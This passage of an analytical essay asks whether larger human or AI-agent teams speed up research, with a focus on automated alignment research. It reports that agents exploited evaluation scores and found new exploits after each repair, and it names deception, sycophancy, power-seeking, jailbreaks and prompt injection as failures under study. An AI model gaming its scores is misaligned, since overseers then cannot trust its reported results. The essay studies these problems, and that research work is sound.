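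This is the best evidence among the human studies that a larger team can reach a result sooner, because random assignment kept larger teams from attracting more talented people. But the evidence comes from only eight teams of 16 or more. The task also had no long chain of steps, since different people could read different posts from the first minute.

The complexity of a task may change how much people gain from working together. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues tested this in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), in which 1,200 people solved puzzles about assigning students to rooms, alone or in groups. On the complex puzzles, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and earned more points per unit of time than the most efficient individual. On the simple puzzles, groups were slower than the fastest individual and less efficient than the most efficient one. But *Better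 together?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern among learners on a room-assignment task, with groups outperforming individuals on the simpler problems. Complexity alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a group will outperform individuals.

Even the favourable result is modest in terms of speed. If a group is only as fast as its fastest member, a manager could get an answer just as quickly by having the same people work separately and taking the first good one.

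### Opposite results from open-source software

Open-source projects last for years and record every change to their code, so researchers can use them to study teams for much longer than hour-long experiments allow. However, researchers have reached opposite conclusions from these records.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects and found that output grew roughly as the number of active developers to the power of 4/3. Doubling the developers multiplied output by about 2.5. In the terms used for research, the returns exponent λ is 1.33, which would mean that output grows more than in proportion to the number of programmers. By contrast, Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 projects and found that output per person fell as teams grew.

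The two groups measured different things:

| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the team | Everyone who contributed in the same 5 days | Everyone who contributed in the past 295 days |
| Output | Files edited in 5 days | Characters changed in 7 days |
| Period behind each estimate | 250 days, with the estimates then averaged | The project's whole history |
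| Projects | 164, most with fewer than 50 contributors | 58, all with more than 50 |

Both results can be true of one project. Suppose five people make 10 edits in a quiet week, and ten people make 25 in the week before a release. Twice as many active people have produced 2.5 times as much output. Over several years, the wider group of contributors grows from 50 to 100 and average output rises from 15 edits a week to 20, so output per contributor falls by a third.

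The second comparison is more relevant to a funder who wants to know what happens after hiring more people. An approaching deadline can lead more people to take part and make each of them work harder, so the weekly figures do not show that the extra people caused the extra output.

Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, suggested that Sornette's and Scholtes's groups disagreed because they had studied different projects, since more-than-proportional growth held only up to about 30 to 50 developers. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. With Sornette's method, 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects showed more-than-proportional growth. With Scholtes's method, 130 of the 159 projects they could trace from Sornette's sample showed less-than-proportional growth. The results therefore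 depended more on the method than on the choice of projects.

Gut and Goldman also found a likely bias in each method. Sornette's group had averaged only the estimates significantly different from zero, which discarded many of the low ones. Scholtes's group had included the first days of each project, when a few people may upload a lot of code they wrote earlier, making small teams look very productive. After Gut and Goldman corrected for both problems, about 85% of all projects still counted as growing more than proportionally under Sornette's method, compared with 37% under Scholtes's. They did not test how much of this gap came from the different time windows.

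Sornette and colleagues offer one explanation that matters for the scarcity claim. In many projects, a few people contribute far more than everyone else. If the distribution is uneven enough, the largest contributor accounts for a substantial share of the total, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. Total output can then grow faster than headcount even if nobody helps anyone else. This probably explains only part of their result. For the Apache web server, the distribution of contributions implies an exponent of about 1.09, but the measured exponent was 1.5. They also acknowledge that their sample favours successful projects.

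*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) gives the most careful estimate, although three of its four authors also wrote the Scholtes study. It covers 201 projects, selected across the whole range of team sizes from 2 people to 1,711, and counts everyone who contributed code within a 42-week period as part of the team. Teams twice as large had 22% to 30% lower output per person, so their total output was still 40% to 56% higher, which gives a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6. At that rate, a team four times the size would need 41% to 51% as long to write the same amount of code, while Soares's definition of stacking requires 25%.

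This estimate controls for how many colleagues' code each person edits and how often they do so. Editing other people's code was associated with much lower productivity, so the loss could be greater in a project where growth forces people to do more of it. But popular projects attract many casual contributors, who lower average productivity without slowing anyone down, so the estimate may overstate the loss from hiring full-time staff.

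Even the choice of software for extracting the records can change a study's conclusion. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three published studies of software projects with four different extraction tools, and the overall conclusion changed in one of the three. Anyone estimating λ from the records of alignment research should choose the definition of a team, the time window and the tools before looking at the results.

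### Small and large scientific teams

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). Small teams more often produced work that scored high on the disruption index, while large teams more often extended recent and popular work. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so a preference for small teams among more original people does not fully explain it.

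The result suggests that funders who want new frameworks should be wary of putting everyone into a few big groups. But nobody assigned these scientists to teams, so team size may reflect the type of project rather than cause the difference. A person with a strange idea may work alone because nobody else believes in it, while a project that extends a known method may need many specialists. The same scientist could choose a small team for the first kind of project and a large team for the second.

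The comparison also depends on the disruption index, which has weaknesses, and it does not measure time. A small team might open a new direction that then takes a large team to finish. If so, a field with only one kind of team could progress more slowly than a field with both.

### A larger team or more teams

A funder who can double the number of researchers on a problem could enlarge the existing team or start a second one. Suppose one team would take a minimum of 15 years, plus a random wait averaging another 15. The wait is exponentially distributed, as in the earlier models of first success.

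| What the funder does | Expected time to a solution |
|---|---|
| Leaves one team as it is | 30 years |
| Starts a second, independent team of the same size | 22.5 years |
| Doubles the team, which speeds up all its work with λ at 0.2 | 26.1 years |
| Doubles the team, which speeds up all its work with λ at 0.55 | 20.5 years |
| Doubles the team, with λ at 0.55, but cannot shorten the first 15 years | 25.2 years |

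If extra people speed up every part of the work, the larger team is better whenever λ is above about 0.42. If the first 15 years are serial, the second team is better for any λ below 1. Someone who believes the serial claim therefore has a reason to prefer more teams, provided the remaining wait varies from team to team.

The second team also has to be independent of the first, so funders might choose teams with different backgrounds and limit contact between them at first. But isolated teams would miss each other's corrections, which made the large crisis-mapping teams better than pooled individuals. The teams could work separately until each had a result, then look for faults in the other's.

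If the main shortage is of people who can lead a new direction, the scarcity claim favours larger teams, because helpers can still speed up a leader. Starting ten teams would achieve little if only two had a leader with a promising approach. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis consistent with this. Among software projects with fewer than 20 contributors, productivity was higher when a few people did most of the work and others contributed occasionally.

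Soares's observation that new leaders did not speed up existing ones is therefore evidence against expecting one large team to form around them, but not against funding them as separate teams.

### How far short tasks inform a problem that may take years

The experiments cover a narrow range of problems, none of which required participants to invent the concepts needed to state them. TopCoder's designers wrote problems that they believed a good programmer could solve in 75 minutes, and Mao's participants knew what a damage report looked like. Any serial floor in these tasks (the minimum time needed however many people work on them) was well under two hours, so the results cannot show whether alignment research has a serial floor of 25 years.

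Longer work could make extra people either more or less useful. Mao and colleagues suspect that an hour was too short for people to specialise, and that larger teams would gain more from longer tasks or experienced members. Over a project lasting years, people can learn one another's strengths and build tools that everyone uses. But they also leave and need replacing, and they accumulate work that newcomers must understand before they can contribute. The software studies cover these longer periods, and the researchers disagree mainly about whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

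The short experiments are more informative about the parts of alignment research that resemble them, such as searching a model for planted flaws, where people divide up a large amount of material and check each other's findings. The crisis-mapping result gives some reason to expect a team of 16 to do this sooner and more accurately than a team of four, but almost no reason to expect 16 theorists to find a missing framework sooner than four would.

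An experimenter could test whether the effect of team size depends on the length of the work by comparing the same team sizes on related problems that take an hour, a week and three months. If the advantage of larger teams shrank steadily as the problems got longer, that would support the headcount claim, even though none of the problems took years. Paying enough people for three months is expensive, which is probably why researchers have mostly studied tasks that take an afternoon or less.

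## Automated researchers working in parallel on alignment tasks

AI agents make longer experiments much cheaper. An agent is a language model that can run code, search the literature and work through many steps without a person directing each one. In two 2026 studies by Anthropic researchers, teams of agents worked on alignment problems for days at a time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* in August. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

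### What copies of one model can and cannot test

Agents also remove the problem of talent selection, because every copy of a model is equally able. If eighteen copies achieve less than twice as much as nine, the cause must be how the work divides or how the copies affect one another, rather than weaker recruits. An experimenter can also rerun the same team from the same starting point, which is impossible with people who already know the answer. Agents also record every failed attempt by default, as Wen and colleagues point out, so a history of their work need not rely on the successes people remember.

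Copies cannot test the scarcity claim directly, because no rare individual can turn up among them. They also share the model's mistaken assumptions, so a single mistake could make them all fail, even though their work varies because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

Imagine a problem on which there is a 40% chance that the model has a blind spot that makes success impossible. If it has no blind spot, each copy has a one-in-ten chance of success, so a single copy succeeds 6% of the time overall. Compare a group of these copies with a group of people who each have a 6% chance, independently of one another:

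| Size of group | Chance that at least one copy succeeds | Chance that at least one person succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 9 | 37% | 43% |
| 100 | 60% | 99.8% |

The shared blind spot makes little difference with nine copies, but with a hundred it accounts for almost every failure, and adding more copies doesn't help. A test with a handful of agents could therefore overstate how well a very large team would do.

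### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model trains a more capable one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Wen and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and the aim was for the student to outperform the teacher.

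The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the teacher's score, S is the student's score after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 65% with the teacher's labels and 80% with correct ones, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model usage.

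Much of that improvement may have been unrelated to the number of agents. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the people's code, could invent new methods, and could ask for a score as often as they liked.

Many of the agents' successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. This is some evidence against the scarcity claim for problems where an automatic score can identify the good ideas. Without such a score, somebody with taste would still have to choose among the ideas.

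The methods worked less reliably on other tasks. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The technical account gives this method a PGR of 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may not have been tested in production, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed, and Anthropic's summary also calls the tested method the most effective one. The researchers suspect that they measured the commercial model's preferences too crudely, since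 they tried only one simple way to measure them. Still, the agents had reached their target very quickly without yet producing anything useful to a developer.

### Ten alignment failures

The August study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one processor.

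Chen and colleagues measured how much of the safety gap a method closed. For each benchmark b,

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

where the baseline is the model's score before the extra training and the optimum is a perfect score. The formula has the same form as PGR, except that the top of the scale is a perfect score instead of the score of a fully supervised student.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their results on them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so agents could not do well by neglecting the hardest benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

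For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours per idea to devise methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers implemented the ideas as written, and the people could not revise them after seeing the scores. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents' advantage over people depends on which results one compares. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six people closed 20% on average. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

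The best human proposal on deception and the agents' best method shared the core idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Repeated trial and error may therefore explain more of the difference than better ideas do. Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well.

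The August methods transferred better than the April ones. For every failure, the top-scoring method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and for nearly all failures they reduced bad behaviour in conversations an AI auditor made up.

One likely reason is that the agents had to improve several benchmarks together. Another team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. Its method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

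A test on a commercial model was more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the score covered only the ten failures and came from the same kind of audit on which Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the model's results. Nobody checked whether the gains would last through further training on other tasks.

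### Why identical agents converge

In both studies, agents tended to settle on the same few approaches. In August, 98% of the proposals for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% of proposals trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. For two alignment failures, the agents switched to a different technique partway through when it scored better, but they mostly switched together.

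In the April study, Wen and colleagues tested a possible remedy by giving each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine had no assigned directions. The first team improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR. The second team soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own labels, but still reached almost three times the human score.

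To measure diversity, they had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of method. They then calculated the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of active agents whose current idea belongs to family i. Nine agents in nine different families give an entropy of 3.2 bits. If six of them choose the same family and the other three each choose a different one, the entropy is 1.4 bits, about what it would be if they had split evenly among 2.7 families. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without assigned directions, but not in the other.

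The comparison amounts to one observation of each condition, because there was only one team of each kind and teammates read one another's findings. A lucky discovery by one agent could have helped the other eight, but the published margins of error come from resampling individual agents, which treats their results as independent.

Chen and colleagues ran a related test with three kinds of team, seven of each, all working on jailbreaks. In the first kind, each of the five agents started from a different human idea. In the second, all five started from the same idea, and in the third, they started with none. All three kinds did about equally well. Teams with five ideas began with more diversity (1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds were near 0.4 bits out of a possible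 3, meaning nearly all recent proposals belonged to one family.

The August comparison is stronger evidence than the April one because it has more teams, but its agents started from detailed proposals, so it is not an exact repeat. In earlier trials for the April study, a large pool of specific ideas had also worked much worse than vague directions. Different starting points may help only if the agents stay apart afterwards, as they did in April. The April team may also have been lucky.

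The August results also leave it unclear how much diversity matters. Averaged over the ten failures, scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run. The agents were exploring slightly more widely then, but early gains are normal in any search because the easy improvements come first.

In two further runs, Chen and colleagues blocked any proposal that another model did not rate as surprising enough. The agents found less familiar methods and scored as well as before or better on the benchmarks. But in the auditor's conversations, the new method was much safer than the usual one for power-seeking and less safe for sycophancy. Agents can evidently explore more widely when forced to, but with one run for each failure, it is hard to say whether the rule improves the result.

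The convergence has at least three possible causes. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites research on two of them. Samples from one model all draw on the same knowledge, unlike human researchers, who each know different things. Agents that communicate may also agree too early. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a third, in which agents keep making the kinds of change that reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved. An organiser could address these causes, respectively, by mixing different models, limiting contact between agents at first, or changing the score.

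Limiting contact between agents might make them less effective. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from seeing one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23% to 17%. But that was a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup had differed by more than six percentage points.

Convergence could be more dangerous when agents judge whether a system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that shared weights, data and training may make AI agents' work more correlated than people's. If twenty copies of one model judge a system safe because they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one copy's judgment, and a developer who counted it as twenty independent judgments would be far too confident.

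### How many agents, and how long each experiment takes

Neither study varied the number of agents on the same task. The April teams had nine agents and most of the August teams had five, but they used different models on different problems. One agent might have taken anywhere from 5 days (if the returns exponent, λ, is 0) to 45 days (if λ is 1) to reach a PGR of 0.97. Other experimenters have varied the number of agents directly.

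Two longer runs in the August study suggest that extra attempts can stop being useful. In each, twelve agents spent seven days trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. On a model with 72 billion parameters, the best acceptable result came 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions did not improve on it. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the best result came 15 hours before the end. More agents might have found these results sooner, but it is unclear whether they would have found anything better. The researchers rejected many higher-scoring methods, mostly because the models had started refusing harmless requests.

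The tasks also had quick experiments, which makes them unusually easy to divide. The five agents produced about 150 scored methods for each failure in two days, or roughly 30 per agent. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days on a long task, and that detecting them may take many such runs. If each attempt took three days and had to build on the last, 30 attempts would take 90 days. More agents could try more variations in each round but could not shorten the rounds, so alignment research could have a minimum duration even if agents did all the thinking instantly.

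Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are less clear-cut. The August researchers likewise limited their conclusions to failures that existing benchmarks and auditing tools can measure. The results of both studies are consistent with the serial claim, because none of the agents had to find a new framework or decide what a solution would look like.

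### Whether the design of evaluations can speed up too

Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People would have to find metrics that agents can improve without exploiting flaws in the metrics. If they are right, adding agents will speed up research only until the agents run out of good problems with trustworthy scores. After that, adding people or agents will speed up research only if it helps produce such evaluations faster.

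Part of this work can clearly be divided among researchers. Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers by hand, to check that the labels were right and that the test measured the intended behaviour. Ten people could check ten benchmarks in about the time it takes one person to check one. Agents might also help. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving evaluation methods.

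Other parts have to happen in order. Jan Leike suggests in *Alignment is not solved* that for less measurable problems, people could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, then refine it until it is hard to exploit. Each revision has to wait until the agents' work reveals what was wrong with the previous one. In the April study, none of the researchers foresaw how agents would exploit the scoring, and the agents found new exploits after each repair. More people might notice more flaws in each round and so need fewer rounds, but they would still have to wait for the agents' work in each one.

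Extra reviewers also help less if they all make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success and that people judge them in systematically flawed ways. Agents that learn to win approval will tend to make the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

The scarcity claim may apply more strongly to choosing what to measure. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the hardest part is turning a vague concern into a precise question and judging whether the question still captures the concern. He expects AI to make senior researchers with good judgement more valuable, and thinks funders should stop paying for people to carry out experiments. But he wrote before either Anthropic study appeared, and his forecast that AI would not replace this judgement within 18 months runs until September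 2027.

An experimenter could test whether designing evaluations speeds up with more people by asking groups of one, four and sixteen to design an evaluation for the same alignment failure. Agents would then optimise a model against each evaluation, and outsiders would check the model with tests none of the groups had seen. If the larger groups reached a given level of reliability much sooner, that would show a speedup, at least for failures people already know to look for.

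## Experiments that vary the number of AI agents and the time they have

Researchers have compared teams of AI agents of different sizes on the same task, mostly in mathematics, programming and machine-learning competitions, and some recorded how long each team took. None of the tasks was an alignment problem, but these experiments come closest to measuring the disputed quantity, how much sooner a larger group reaches a fixed result.

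### Extra effort and extra agents

Ten agents working for an hour may get a better result than one agent working for an hour because they do ten times as much work. An experimenter can check this by letting one agent work for ten hours. If that agent does just as well, using ten agents only produced the result sooner.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, made this comparison with a model they had trained to work in teams. A lead agent can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. They share files, post on a message board and can read everything their teammates have done. The researchers compared the team with three alternatives:

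- One agent that stops when it considers the task finished.
- One agent that may not submit an answer until it has written as much as the whole team.
- Eight agents that never communicate, and another copy that reads their answers and picks one.

The experiments compared all of these setups on 14 benchmarks, and the team of agents beat the ordinary single agent on 11. On those 11, making one agent work longer recovered about four fifths of the team's gain, so most of the improvement came from the extra work. On olympiad-level proofs, for example, the ordinary agent scored 23.8%, the team 39.0% and the longer-working agent 38.8%.

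The team was much faster, though. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, it reached similar scores in about a third of the time that the longer-working agent needed. If speed grows as the number of agents to the power λ, then 9^λ = 3, and

λ = ln 3 / ln 9 = 0.5

Nine agents that divided the work perfectly would have needed a ninth of the single agent's time. The team and the single agent wrote the same amount, so on average only about three of the nine can have been writing at once. On most benchmarks, the longest chain of dependent steps contained 26% to 50% of the team's output, and working on the rest in parallel could not shorten that chain.

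Zarov and colleagues calculated these times by replaying the record of each run at standard speeds of 50 tokens a second for writing and 15,000 for reading, then adding the measured time for running tools. This removes delays caused by busy computers, but it assumes there is enough hardware for nine agents to each write as fast as one agent working alone.

The average also includes cases where the team finished sooner but did worse. On a set of hard software repairs, the team took 46 minutes per task and solved 23.5% of the tasks, while the single agent working longer took 187 minutes and solved 29.4%. The team was about four times faster, but this is not evidence of a higher λ because it solved fewer tasks.

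The eight separate agents had similar average scores to the team but took about 1.8 times as long, because the copy choosing between them had to wait for the slowest agent. Stopping at the first success would have saved time, but would have required a reliable way to recognise success.

The comparison may favour the team because about 90% of the text the model produced in training came from team runs. The researchers lacked the resources to train a second model purely to work alone. Two other models without this training did worse in the same kind of team than they did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Working in a group seems to be partly a skill, at least for these models.

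### A constant exponent or a floor

If λ stayed at 0.5, 81 agents would be nine times as fast as one. But Amdahl's law also gives the threefold speed-up with nine agents if a quarter of the job is serial, since 1/(0.25 + 0.75/9) = 3. Under that law, 81 agents would be only 3.9 times as fast as one, and no number of agents could be more than four times as fast. Comparing only two team sizes cannot show which prediction is right.

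*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an advisor agent assigns experiments to workers, which try to improve a program. Groups of 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers tried to speed up a small program for a simulated processor, and each group had a total of a billion tokens. The four groups' final programs took between 1,107 and 1,113 processor cycles, so the elapsed time is a fair guide to how long each group took to reach nearly the same result.

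The table compares the measured hours with two curves, each chosen to match the times for one worker and for 15.

| Workers | Measured hours | Constant λ of 0.70 | Amdahl's law with 9% serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 3 | 39 | 46 | 39 |
| 7 | 18 | 25 | 22 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Amdahl's law comes closer at both middle sizes. It implies a minimum time of about nine hours, and going from 7 workers to 15 saved much less time than going from 3 to 7. This is only weak evidence that the curve flattens, because most sizes had only one run and each group may have found its best program well before it used up its tokens. The system also plans its work in rounds, so the flattening may come from the software rather than the problem.

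On four larger programming tasks, 15 workers used up their tokens 7.3 times as fast as one worker, and neither curve clearly fits better. A single worker did best on one task, three workers did best on another, and seven did best on the other two. Some of this is probably luck, because there was only one run per size. On one task, the scores for 1, 3, 7 and 15 workers were 14.8, 45.2, 18.1 and 38.1, with no clear trend.

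After a quarter of the tokens had been used, the program from seven workers still took 1,488 cycles, compared with 1,151 for the program from a single worker. This difference had disappeared by the end, but an experimenter who stopped at the quarter mark would have concluded that dividing the work wastes a lot of effort.

### The AIRA2 formula

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, fitted an equation to both the number of agents and the time they had. Their agents entered 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build machine-learning models. Each agent took an existing solution from a shared pool, tried to improve it and returned the new version. The researchers ran 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents for up to 72 hours and measured the average percentile P that they would have reached among the human entrants. With N agents and t hours, the equation is

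P = 100 · g / (g + 1),  g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

The best fit had α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854, with logarithms to base 10. For eight agents and 24 hours, the two logarithms are

log(2.631 × 24 + 1) = 1.81 and log(4.854 × 8 + 1) = 1.60

This makes g about 2.81 and P = 100 × 2.81/3.81, or about 74. The agents reached 71.8. For one agent over the same time, the equation gives 57, and the agent reached 56.8.

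The equation also gives the time needed to reach a fixed result. Eight agents reach a P of about 60 in three hours, while one agent needs about 36 hours, so eight agents are 12 times as fast. This corresponds to a λ of about 1.2. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that the larger group keeps a more varied pool of solutions and is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre one. But each agent also had its own graphics processor, so this λ describes the effect of adding researchers and computing power together. A funder who hired people without buying more computing power should expect a smaller speedup.

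The equation cannot show whether there is a serial floor, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a form in which P approaches 100 as the number of agents grows, however short the time. It implies that about 130,000 agents could reach the 76th percentile in one hour, whereas eight agents took 72 hours. That would be impossible in some of these competitions, where training and testing a single model takes hours. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but this is not evidence against a floor, since the chosen form rules one out. Replacing t with t − t₀ would add a floor of t₀ hours.

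Judging by the measurements, the benefit of adding agents may have been levelling off. The equation predicts that eight agents should score about four points higher than four agents at both 24 and 72 hours. They scored only 0.6 points higher at 24 hours and 0.5 points lower at 72. The standard errors are over three points, so the gap between prediction and measurement could be due to chance.

For a fixed budget of C agent-hours, the equation gives the best number of agents as √(γC/β). With 192 agent-hours, that is ten agents for about 19 hours. If the budget doubles, the best plan uses about 1.4 times as many agents for about 1.4 times as long. The researchers claim this result only for their own system. It also assumes no floor, and with a floor the best plan would put more of a small budget into time.

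### Duplicated work and exhausted searches

Extra agents achieve little if they repeat one another's work. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the advisor from assigning experiments, the workers repeatedly built the same feature. Starting from identical saved states, groups without assignments made between 10% and 84% less progress over the next 100 million tokens. In another system they tested, two agents added the same feature to the same program and got the same score. Both then worked on the next feature too, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

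The advisor coordinated the workers using less than 0.6% of the tokens. That low overhead is a possible answer to Soares, who had failed to get research leaders to work in one direction. But the advisor could compare experiments by their scores and the workers did what it assigned, whereas alignment leaders disagree about which results count as progress and are free to ignore each other's advice.

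Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested sharing more directly. Eight agents that built on the shared pool reached 76.0 after 72 hours, compared with 65.2 for eight that always started from scratch. A single agent that kept building on its own solutions reached 63.5, so most of the benefit of having eight agents disappeared when they could not share. However, the agents that started from scratch also lost access to their own earlier attempts, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from losing access to other agents' work.

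Reliable scoring mattered just as much. When the eight agents tested their own solutions, they scored 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one agent with a hidden, consistent test, and they had made no further progress by 72 hours. Alignment has few trustworthy scores, so this may be the most relevant result in the study.

A group can also stop improving because its members keep repeating old approaches. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four separate agents that together cost the same, running each setup three times. The four agents did better on three of four tasks. They scored 21% higher on a programming-contest problem and 10% higher on an algorithm problem, and their program for a simulated processor took 14% fewer cycles. They did no better at improving the training of a small language model.

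Those gains may come from shorter sessions rather than from working in parallel. Each of the four agents had a quarter of the money, so its session was shorter, and agents became more cautious as their sessions went on. On the contest problem, they began by changing around 100 lines of code at a time, but by the end the single agent was changing only a few. A fairer test of parallel work would also give the single agent four fresh starts.

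Tan and colleagues found that a fresh start helped agents that had stopped improving on the contest problem. They either let the agents continue or erased everything except the best solution so far. Continuing improved the score by 1.4% to 1.9%. Starting fresh improved it by 4.5% for one agent, 7.0% for four separate agents and 9.2% for four that could see one another's solutions, at little more than half the cost. The results varied too much between runs to say with confidence that the four agents that shared solutions gained most.

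The agents' accumulated history was limiting their progress, but an observer who saw only the flat stretch might have concluded that the problem itself had a limit that extra agents could not overcome. This resembles Soares's idea that some theories must wait for a new generation, except that these researchers could produce one whenever they liked. A human field that has stopped speeding up could mislead observers in the same way, because newcomers who know only its best result might help even if those who absorb all of its past work do not.

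### Tasks on which coordination helps or harms

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from three companies. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total computing power. The effect of using a team ranged from an 81% improvement to a 70% decline:

| Task | Change from a single agent |
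|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a lead agent coordinating the others | +81% |
| Searching the web, with agents exchanging findings directly | +9% |
| A planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones | −39% to −70%, depending on the kind of team |

Financial analysis divides easily because one agent can look up revenue while another examines costs. In the planning game, each agent had to understand what the others had already done, and the messages between them took computing power that a single agent would have used for the plan.

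The planning game is the closest of these tasks to what Soares calls serial work, and its results agree with the serial claim. But the total effort was fixed, so each agent in a team could do less than an agent working alone. A funder can hire a second researcher without reducing the first one's time. A second researcher who cannot help costs the funder money, but slows the work only if they take up the first one's time, as students and junior colleagues often do.

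Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could complete more than about 45% of a task. Some of this is inevitable because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but it may also mean that extra agents help less as models improve. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back for testing, but explained only 37% of the variation in performance. It is therefore better for choosing how to organise a team than for predicting how much a team will gain.

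More recent tests with stronger models also found modest benefits. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a programming benchmark, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, but the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Vals AI let the teams spend more in total, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain the weak result.

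Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5 cover the largest range of fixed team sizes. Zarov and colleagues report that teams of one to a hundred agents worked on 24-hour tasks, and that scores rose with diminishing returns as teams grew. On one set of tasks, writing mathematics in Lean, a team of a hundred organised itself into two levels, with about a dozen agents directing most of the others. On another task, agents running the same model kept a flat structure. The tests measured scores after a fixed 24 hours, not how much sooner a larger team would reach a given score, so they give no value for λ. They do suggest that adding agents can still help well beyond the nine in the Avalon teams.

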